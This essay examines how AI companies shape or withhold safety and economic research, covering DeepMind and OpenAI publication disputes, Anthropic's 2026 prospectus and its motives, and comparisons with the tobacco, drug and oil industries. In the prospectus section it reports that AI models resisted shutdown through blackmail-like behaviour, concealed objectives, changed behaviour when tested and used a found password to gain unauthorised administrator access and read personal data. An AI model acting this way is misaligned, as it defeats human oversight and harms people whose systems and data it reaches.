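Google DeepMind later tightened its own publication rules, largely to stop competitors from using its work. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The company had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

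One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Google therefore had a good commercial reason to become more careful about publishing, though the public would have lost a great deal if Google had been as careful in 2017.

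According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain this, because such results don't tell a competitor how to build anything. The scientists also said the company had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as self-protection. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which each company exposed the other's faults. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

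Outsiders still know little about how strictly DeepMind applies the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, described the rules again in August without mentioning any relaxation. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical hiring, suggested that the rules had made the lab less attractive to researchers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve research and engineering staff for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Because that comparison begins almost two years before the *Financial Times* report, it can't show how much of the fall was due to the rules. Current and former staff also blamed better offers elsewhere, low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products.

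In September 2026 Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports fears inside the company that this could make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The people who decide what the team works on would also be responsible for persuading governments to accept Google's positions, though the move doesn't by itself block any paper.

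Some DeepMind employees also had contracts that forbade them to criticise the company, even after they left. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion about the clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes one employee as saying that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people". According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts, but the old agreements remain in dispute. Deleting the clause would be more reassuring than promising not to enforce it, because later managers could decide to enforce it.

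*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with helping to bring about the change. Liguori was protesting against Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, not a blocked paper, but a ban on criticism affects both kinds of complaint. It also makes it harder for former researchers to say that a paper was blocked.

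### What Wired reported about OpenAI

In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (Wired, December 2025), four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly out of frustration. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that an outside economist who had worked with OpenAI, also unnamed, alleged that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology.

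Tom Cunningham, one of the two, left in September. According to eWeek's summary, his parting message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other outlets put it more strongly. Landymore writes that Cunningham said the team was acting like a "propaganda arm", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that it was essentially already functioning as an advocacy arm. Even the milder version is a serious complaint, but a researcher's feeling pulled towards advocacy does not show that OpenAI suppressed a paper.

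Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should "build solutions" as well as publish research about them. He argued that because OpenAI releases AI as well as researching it, people expect the company "to take agency for the outcomes".

Kwon has a point, because a company that discovers its product is hurting people should do more than write a paper about it. But the principle could easily be misused. Reporting a problem is often the first step toward solving it, and there are some problems no company can fix, such as an economy-wide shortage of entry-level jobs. If researchers had to wait for a solution before publishing, the worst findings would take the longest to come out. The quoted parts of the memo don't impose this condition, though an economist deciding what to work on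 next might well infer it.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. This doesn't really answer the allegation, because a team can grow and cover more subjects while its managers become more selective about which results they release.

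Gizmodo also reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political crisis management. This is some of the best evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the atmosphere. It shows that the executive responsible for OpenAI's public position also had authority over its economists, but it doesn't show how he used that authority.

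### Testing the allegation

None of these press accounts names a paper that OpenAI blocked, delayed or rewrote. Outsiders therefore have to start from what the company released, whereas reporters on the Google cases could compare drafts with published versions.

The natural baseline is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which Pamela Mishkin and others wrote before OpenAI had a chief economist. It estimated how many American workers do tasks that language models could speed up. Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig both helped write *How People Use ChatGPT*, which came out in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. That month OpenAI (2025) published a paper from its global affairs unit promoting AI training for workers. In April 2026, four months after the Wired report, OpenAI's economists released *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of which jobs faced the most disruption.

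| Date | Publication | Main message | Unfavourable to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *GPTs are GPTs* | About 19 percent of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected | Partly: large exposure, but no forecast of job losses |
| September 2025 | *How People Use ChatGPT* | Use is widespread and creates economic value | No |
| September 2025 | OpenAI paper on jobs and training | Training can prepare workers for AI, though nobody can say how many jobs will change by when | No |
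| Late 2025 | Report on AI at work | AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day | No |
| April 2026 | OpenAI study of job disruption | 18 percent of US jobs face relatively higher risk in the near term | Partly: many jobs at risk, but more likely to change or expand than disappear |

The three publications from late 2025 are all positive, but that is only weak support for the critics. Three is a small number, and two of them came from studies of how people use the product, which would tend to find benefits even if nobody interfered, because people who get nothing out of ChatGPT stop using it and its logs, like Claude's, don't record lost jobs.

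The April study counts somewhat against the strongest version of the allegation, because a company determined to hide all bad news would probably not have published it. The study put 18% of jobs at relatively higher risk, which is nearly 29 million in an economy with about 160 million jobs, although Morningstar presented the result as reassuring ("just 18%"). OpenAI warned against "understating long-run impact" as well as overstating immediate disruption. However, it released the study after the Wired report, when it had a good reason to show that it could discuss the subject.

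One OpenAI job advertisement describes highly advanced AI as "a potential source of economic disruption", and another calls the economists the company's hub for "understanding and communicating" the economic effects of AI. Neither advertisement is dated, so they don't show that the team's purpose changed.

A list of publications cannot show whether a company withholds unfavourable research. Suppose that one company completes seven studies, including one with unfavourable results, and publishes them all. Another completes ten, including four with unfavourable results, shelves three of those four and publishes the rest. Outsiders would see seven papers from each company, one of them unfavourable. To tell the companies apart, they would need a list of the studies each had started, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

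A series of favorable papers doesn't prove that a company suppressed unfavorable findings, because the results may have been favorable. Independent evidence on jobs was mixed in 2025, so an honest team could have reported benefits from the product and little visible harm in the wider economy.

I think a moderate version of the allegation is probably true, namely that OpenAI's economists were under growing pressure to consider how their results would look, and that some found it hard to publish on harm. Several people reported this independently of the company, the reporting line made such pressure likely, and OpenAI's reply did not address it. The claim that OpenAI hid a particular important finding remains unproven. Cunningham now works at METR, so he had no obvious commercial reason to damage OpenAI, but he may also have expected more openness than most corporate economists do.

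OpenAI has since made some arrangements that could help. It works with outside economists and graduate students, and some academics, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, join the team part-time to lead their own projects. Like the professors on leave at Anthropic, these academics have university posts to fall back on. But OpenAI still selects the visitors and controls the data, and much would depend on whether their contracts guarantee that they can publish.

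### Who left over publishing

Miles Brundage had made a similar complaint under his own name a year before the Wired report. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as head of its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for AI that can match people at most work. In his farewell post he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. He accepted that companies need some constraints on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's, but he thought they had become too much.

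This makes Brundage's account particularly credible. He did not object to review in principle, and he named Sam Altman among the people who had commented on a draft of the post. His explanation also doesn't depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. If lawyers, communications staff and policy staff each have a reasonable objection to one paragraph in ten, a paper that has to satisfy all of them may lose its most interesting parts.

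According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Brundage also left because he thought that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, so he would be more persuasive outside it. OpenAI was breaking up his team and transferring its economists to Chatterji, which Meyer suspected might have finally prompted him to leave. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. He hesitated to accept because they might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

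Meyer also recalls an earlier dispute, in 2023, when Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was supposed to oversee Altman, and she had written the paper as an outside researcher. If a director could get into trouble over a mild comparison with a competitor, junior staff would have had reason to be careful.

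Most of the other well-known departures were over issues other than publication. Hitzig left over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI, resigned in May 2024 because he thought safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained that August. He said people had been giving up one by one as OpenAI became more commercial. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler called the race to build such AI a "very risky gamble". Suchir Balaji objected to how OpenAI used copyrighted data.

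OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. He left later that year. These changes may have weakened research that was independent of the product teams, but closing a team doesn't necessarily mean blocking its papers, and people leave research jobs for many reasons.

Only Brundage, Cunningham and at least one colleague of Cunningham's, whom Wired did not name, are on record as leaving largely because of the conditions for research and publication. The other departures are evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Journalists often list them all together, which makes the evidence of suppressed research look much stronger than it is. The other departures also suggest that fewer people willing to criticise the company from inside remained, which could make later publications less critical even if nobody changed the review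 rules.

From at least 2019, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company. The practice became public in 2024 only because Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped it. Accounts from before then therefore probably understate how many people were unhappy about publishing or anything else.

### Shaping research without falsifying it

A company can influence what its researchers tell the public as early as the choice of research question, without changing any data. Google's rule required researchers to consult the company before starting work on a sensitive topic, so they could drop a subject without ever writing a draft. This leaves much less evidence than a rejected paper because there is no study to leak, and the researcher may later say sincerely that the company never censored her.

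Delaying a paper can be almost as effective as refusing to publish it. After a six-month embargo, a paper about a fault in one of DeepMind's Gemini 4 models might well concern a model that most customers had stopped using, and the company could truthfully reply that it had since released a better one. Delay also matters when legislators are about to vote, because evidence published a month after the vote is of little use to them. Reviewers can cause such delays without planning to, just by asking for one more round of changes.

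Lawyers worried about future lawsuits may let a paper report a finding but remove the sentence that explains why it matters, much as Google's reviewers did with the paper on memorised text. Specialists can usually work out the implication themselves, but journalists and legislators may not.

Changes in tone can have a similar effect. A paper can report on its first page that a tool saves workers an hour a day, and on its twentieth that the tool makes new staff less able to work alone. Both findings could be correct, and most readers would still remember only the first. After the researchers have finished, press offices also influence what readers notice by choosing which result to put in the headline and which papers to announce.

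Managers can also change the research by changing who does it. They can hire economists who already expect large benefits from AI, move critics to product work, or put a team under an executive whose job is lobbying. These decisions are often impossible to distinguish from ordinary management. DeepMind, for example, reassigned most of the researchers behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, many of them to commercial projects. DeepMind will presumably publish less biology as a result, whether or not that was the intent.

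All of these practices encourage self-censorship. Gebru said that Google had "watered down" her team's results before 2020, after discussions with public relations and policy staff. Researchers who go through this repeatedly learn which sentences cause trouble and may leave them out of later drafts. MIT Technology Review didn't name the language-model paper's other Google authors, because Bender feared that the company would retaliate against them. Seeing a well-known colleague lose her job in a dispute over a paper probably also made other researchers more cautious, whatever the official reason for her departure.

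Self-censorship is also the hardest of these to measure. A company may truthfully report that it rejects few or no papers, either because its reviewers are tolerant or because its researchers have learned what not to submit. Anonymous surveys asking staff whether they have dropped a project because of the likely reaction would be more informative, and a company confident in its openness could let an outside group run one.

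### When review is justified

Companies have good reasons to read their researchers' papers before publication. A description of a new training method could let competitors benefit from work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Papers based on users' conversations might identify people who never agreed to appear in them. Google's study of memorised text was about models that can reveal personal data, so the researchers had to choose their printed examples carefully. Security findings may have to wait for coordinated disclosure.

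Reviewers can also catch mistakes, which can be damaging when a paper carries a famous company's name. A gloomy report by Citrini Research about AI destroying office jobs and dragging down the economy shook financial markets some months before OpenAI's economists published their April study. An equally gloomy paper from OpenAI would probably have had a larger effect, so checking its figures with unusual care would have been sensible.

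A useful test of a publication rule is whether reviewers would also apply it to a paper that made the company look good. Google's two-week notice period easily passes, as does an embargo on new training methods, which are worth protecting whether or not the paper is flattering. The instruction to strike a positive tone clearly fails, and so does withholding a comparison because Google's model performed worse. Dean's objection to missing references would pass only if Google also blocked enthusiastic papers about language models for ignoring research on the models' harms, and Le Roux's experience suggests that it did not.

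Who makes the objection also matters. A security engineer can give reasons for a cut that another researcher could check, such as that a paragraph would help someone attack an unrepaired system, while a public relations officer's job is to protect the company's image. Google's sensitive-topics process brought legal, policy and public relations staff into the same review, which made legitimate objections hard to distinguish from self-serving ones. Gebru asked who had objected to her paper and on what grounds, and Dean's email lists this request among the conditions Google refused to meet.

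## Warnings to investors and the dispute over motives

Google's legal and public relations staff gave its researchers reasons to leave out bad news. When a company sells shares, its lawyers have reason to include bad news, because investors can sue over omissions. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is therefore useful to compare with what the company told everyone else about the dangers of AI.

### Why companies list risks for investors

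A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. In the United States, it is the main part of Form S-1, the registration statement that the company files with the stock market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company must include a section on "risk factors", the things that could make the shares lose value.

The SEC doesn't vouch for the prospectus. Anthropic states on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The pressure to be accurate comes mainly from the threat of lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or misleads them by leaving one out, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An essay on a company's website carries much less of this legal risk.

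Lawyers will want evidence for every statement about something that has already happened. For future dangers, the safest course is to list everything. An extra paragraph costs almost nothing and omitting one could cost billions, so a lawyer would include a one-in-a-thousand danger as readily as a one-in-ten danger. Companies usually say only that something "could" happen. A reader can therefore learn more from the incidents a company admits than from the length of its list.

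A prospectus also deals with harm mainly as it affects shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. A passage quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, supports his complaint. The passage is about models developing too fast for the company's safety measures, and it ends by listing safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to Anthropic's reputation and harm to its business as possible consequences.

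### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business problems, such as enormous commitments to pay for computing power.

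The most unusual warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". The company could hardly have avoided doing so, because in September Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out that if the company underplayed the risk, one of its own research leads would be on record contradicting the filing.

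Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. According to Nolan, the company wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

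An earlier version of the filing had similar passages. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*, relays a Reuters report on it from late September, a month before the public filing. In that version, Anthropic described attempts by its models to conceal or manipulate information, and conceded that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. It also included the line about existential risk.

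The statements about past events are the most useful part. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is less reassuring because the company also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives.

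In the hostile commentary *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) quotes two further admissions about AI that helps build its successors. A flaw in today's models could spread to later ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models". Anthropic might also not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. Since August, the company's threshold for automated research has been a doubling in the pace of progress, which is of limited use if the company may cross it without noticing.

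### How this compares with what it told others

Anthropic's leaders have used very different language for different audiences. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. None of the passages reporters quoted from the prospectus includes a probability.

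These statements don't strictly contradict each other. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disaster can also think the odds are good. The August Risk Report, which rated the risk from misaligned models "low", covered models that existed in July, while the prospectus also covers future models. But someone who read only one of these documents would get a very different impression from someone who read only another.

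Reporters and specialists also disagreed about the tone of the prospectus. Mills called it "unusually candid". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both judgements are reasonable, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares and Mowshowitz with what its own staff believe.

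In March, Jack Clark called safety research a "profit center", but The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The statement to investors is probably closer to the truth, since Anthropic could be sued over it.

The other difference concerns recursive self-improvement. In June the Institute presented this as a danger serious enough to justify having the option to pause. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. The company can reconcile the two positions by saying, as it did in June, that it would pause only if its rivals did. Still, an investor who believed the prospectus would have little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down first.

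### The timing of the June paper

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The Institute published "When AI builds itself" three days later, although some press accounts put the gap at about a week. The shares went on sale on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the offering was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

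Some commentators were immediately suspicious. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, accepted that Anthropic's safety work was real but thought that issuing loud warnings while preparing to sell shares created "an obvious uncomfortable dynamic". A paper reporting that engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to would appeal to investors.

The dates alone prove little, because each project was probably well under way before the other became public. The Institute had promised on 7 May to publish information about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and a company needs months to prepare a share sale. The sale might explain why the company published that week, but not why it holds the view, since its leaders had been issuing warnings for years. Amodei and Clark helped announce GPT-2 in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed.

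Outsiders can investigate part of this question by checking whether the existential warning was in the June draft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publicly file its confidential drafts, as well as the final form, at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. If the warning was in the June draft, Hubinger's statement in September can't have forced the company to add it. If it appeared only later, the lawyers may have been reacting to the company's own researchers.

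If Anthropic had issued its warnings mainly to sell shares, it should have issued fewer after the sale on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei asked Congress to impose a waiting period on new breakthrough models, which would probably not please people who had just bought the stock. However, insiders still own most of the company, so they still have an interest in its share price.

### The rival explanations

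A reasonable argument supports David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A safety test or an audit costs a developer about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so requiring them burdens small firms more. Anthropic already tests its models for catastrophic risks and would have less to change than a newcomer. Anthropic's opposition to open-weight models is also consistent with the charge.

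Anthropic's other requests fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. In a policy framework for advanced AI, the company wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Even then, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only on specific matters, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and to leave people's other claims under state law intact. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak national law and protection from lawsuits.

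Other critics regard the warnings as advertising. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public. In September, for example, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. An investor could easily read this as a forecast that Anthropic's products will improve rapidly.

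Anthropic says its warnings are sincere. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The best evidence for their sincerity is how long they have held these views, and that staff such as Hubinger express them even when it makes trouble for the company's lawyers. They could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.

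*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released the day before the share sale, says that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the effort. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig.

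The signatories don't agree about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, while Steven Pinker has long dismissed such fears and Guillaume Verdon campaigns for faster development. They could all sign because the statement doesn't address whether Anthropic's warnings are true. It is therefore a widely shared judgment of the company's consistency, but almost no evidence about the danger. A few signatories also have business interests at stake, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin, who runs his own AI company. The word "quietly" is also unfair, since Anthropic published the February policy and its chief science officer publicly defended the change.

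The day after the statement, Soares made a more careful argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his usual name, So8res (2026). He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

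Soares's main example is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to the motives of Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". Few viewers would have guessed that he had put it at 10 to 25 percent. If a slowdown requires public support for strict rules, as Anthropic seems to believe, an evasive answer on television wastes an easy opportunity to build that support.

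### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic's basic reply is that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it's better to have careful developers at the front. From there it can study the most capable models, show that safe products sell, and influence laws and competitors. It therefore presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risk, since the money helps it stay at the frontier.

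The argument depends on how Anthropic's presence affects other developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superhuman AI would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if a rival built it and 15 percent if Anthropic did, and that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building it first. By competing, Anthropic lowers the overall risk from 20 percent to about 18.3 percent. But if the extra competition makes every developer hurry, and this adds two percentage points to both figures, the overall risk is about 20.3 percent, slightly higher than if Anthropic had not competed.

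OpenAI said it would support outside reviews like those Anthropic had offered, which suggests that a careful competitor can improve others' behaviour. But Keverenge reports that in the September version of the prospectus Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay at the frontier, and acknowledged that safety work competes with this for money, computing power and talent. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, and Anthropic's founders would lose a great deal of money if they decided that the second was larger.

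### What each explanation predicts

Many of the facts people cite in this dispute would be unsurprising whatever Anthropic's motives were. The table compares four simple explanations, and it separates the case where the company is sincere and acts on its beliefs from the case where it is sincere but doesn't act on them.

| Observation | Seeking favourable rules | Advertising | Sincere, and acts on it | Sincere, but doesn't act on it |
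|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned investors of existential risk | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Opposes open-weight models | Fits well | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Admitted that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits |
| Asked Congress to preserve much of state law | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits well | Fits |
| Dropped its promise to stop alone | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits well |

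The warning in the prospectus is the most dramatic item, but it is the least useful for judging motives because almost any competent lawyer would have insisted on it once Amodei and Hubinger had made their views public. Its wording counts slightly against the explanation that such warnings are advertising. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize it in a document written for them, yet Mowshowitz found that the company wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

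A company interested only in sales might well have published the June paper, whose figures make its products look impressive. It would have had much less reason to reveal in August that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for tens of thousands of contractors. The admission shows carelessness rather than power and gives regulators a reason to be stricter with Anthropic. The company may have feared that a contractor would reveal the fault first, so the disclosure wasn't entirely selfless, but it is still hard to explain as marketing.

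Anthropic's decision to keep building more powerful models doesn't show whether its fears are sincere. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone, and that stopping alone would achieve nothing, could do what Amodei is doing, but so could someone who cared only about money. Choices that have little effect on the company's ability to compete are better evidence, because a sincere company couldn't blame competition for getting them wrong.

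Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict his own company. But City AM also cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the government said the institute and Anthropic continued to work closely together. Amodei also did not give Cooper a straight answer, which he could have done without delaying any models.

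The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings but give themselves the benefit of the doubt whenever acting on them would be expensive. Neither advertising nor regulatory capture alone explains enough of it, though either motive could influence which warnings the company promotes. The critics are right that Anthropic's conduct falls short of its words, but they tend to understate how much it has disclosed and how unusual some of its policy requests are.

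A more decisive test would be for Anthropic to delay a profitable model for safety reasons while its rivals carried on. It did something similar in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it had no public shareholders then. The law wouldn't prevent it from doing so again, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The directors therefore couldn't simply blame the stock market if they decided against a delay.

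## What company research in other industries shows

Cigarette makers, oil companies and social media companies also studied the dangers of their own products, and lawsuits, leaks and the passage of time have revealed much of what they knew. In medicine, researchers can compare thousands of broadly similar studies to measure how the results vary with who paid for them.

### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

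The best measurements come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. The reviewers collected 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding, then pooled the comparisons that were similar enough. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

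Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would, and the other 36 or so would not. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for doctors of an earlier version of the review, gives a similar ratio of 1.24 for favourable results. The newer version covers research published up to early 2015.

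Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored and non-sponsored studies were about equally good at assigning patients to treatments fairly and following them up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often.

A company can get favourable results from a well-run trial by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Beating a placebo is usually easier than beating a rival's best product. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of the drugs they expect to work. Lundh and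 colleagues still attribute the difference to an industry bias that the standard checks miss, and Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that nobody had a validated way to detect it.

The effect may be larger in fields with looser rules. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturers paid for the study. Odds make a difference look larger than the ratios in the Cochrane review do, but going from 50 to 64 favourable studies in 100 raises the odds only about 1.8 times. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 others.

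Readers can therefore learn only so much from checking the methods of AI companies' research. They should also ask whether the company chose an easy question. For example, in its February Risk Report, Anthropic tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR thought partial automation could also be dangerous.

The Cochrane review is much less informative about harms, which are the main subject of most risk advisories. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

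### The tobacco industry's research council

In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, the main American cigarette companies announced in newspapers across the country that they would pay for research on tobacco and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists for more than four decades. Clarence Cook Little, a well-known cancer researcher, became its scientific director.

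Many of those scientists did good work, but much of it was about the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, not whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could then point to the programme as proof that they took the question seriously and that scientists hadn't yet answered it. Industry lawyers also chose some "special projects" because they were likely to help in court. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades.

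The scientists didn't have to falsify anything for this to work, and most of them probably didn't want to help the companies mislead anyone. Food companies seem to have shaped research in a similar way. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a study of food industry-sponsored projects, which found that 40 percent of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, while only 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, but it is also a much more convenient research subject than processed food for a company that sells snacks.

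For the same reason, the number of safety papers an AI company publishes is weak evidence of its candour. It matters more whether the papers cover the harms its own products are most likely to cause.

### Exxon's forecasts

Unlike most of the tobacco council's scientists, Exxon's worked directly on the danger from their employer's product. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for temperature forecasts. They found 16, which company scientists had reported in seven internal memos and five papers between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the company's scientists had built or run, typically with outside researchers.

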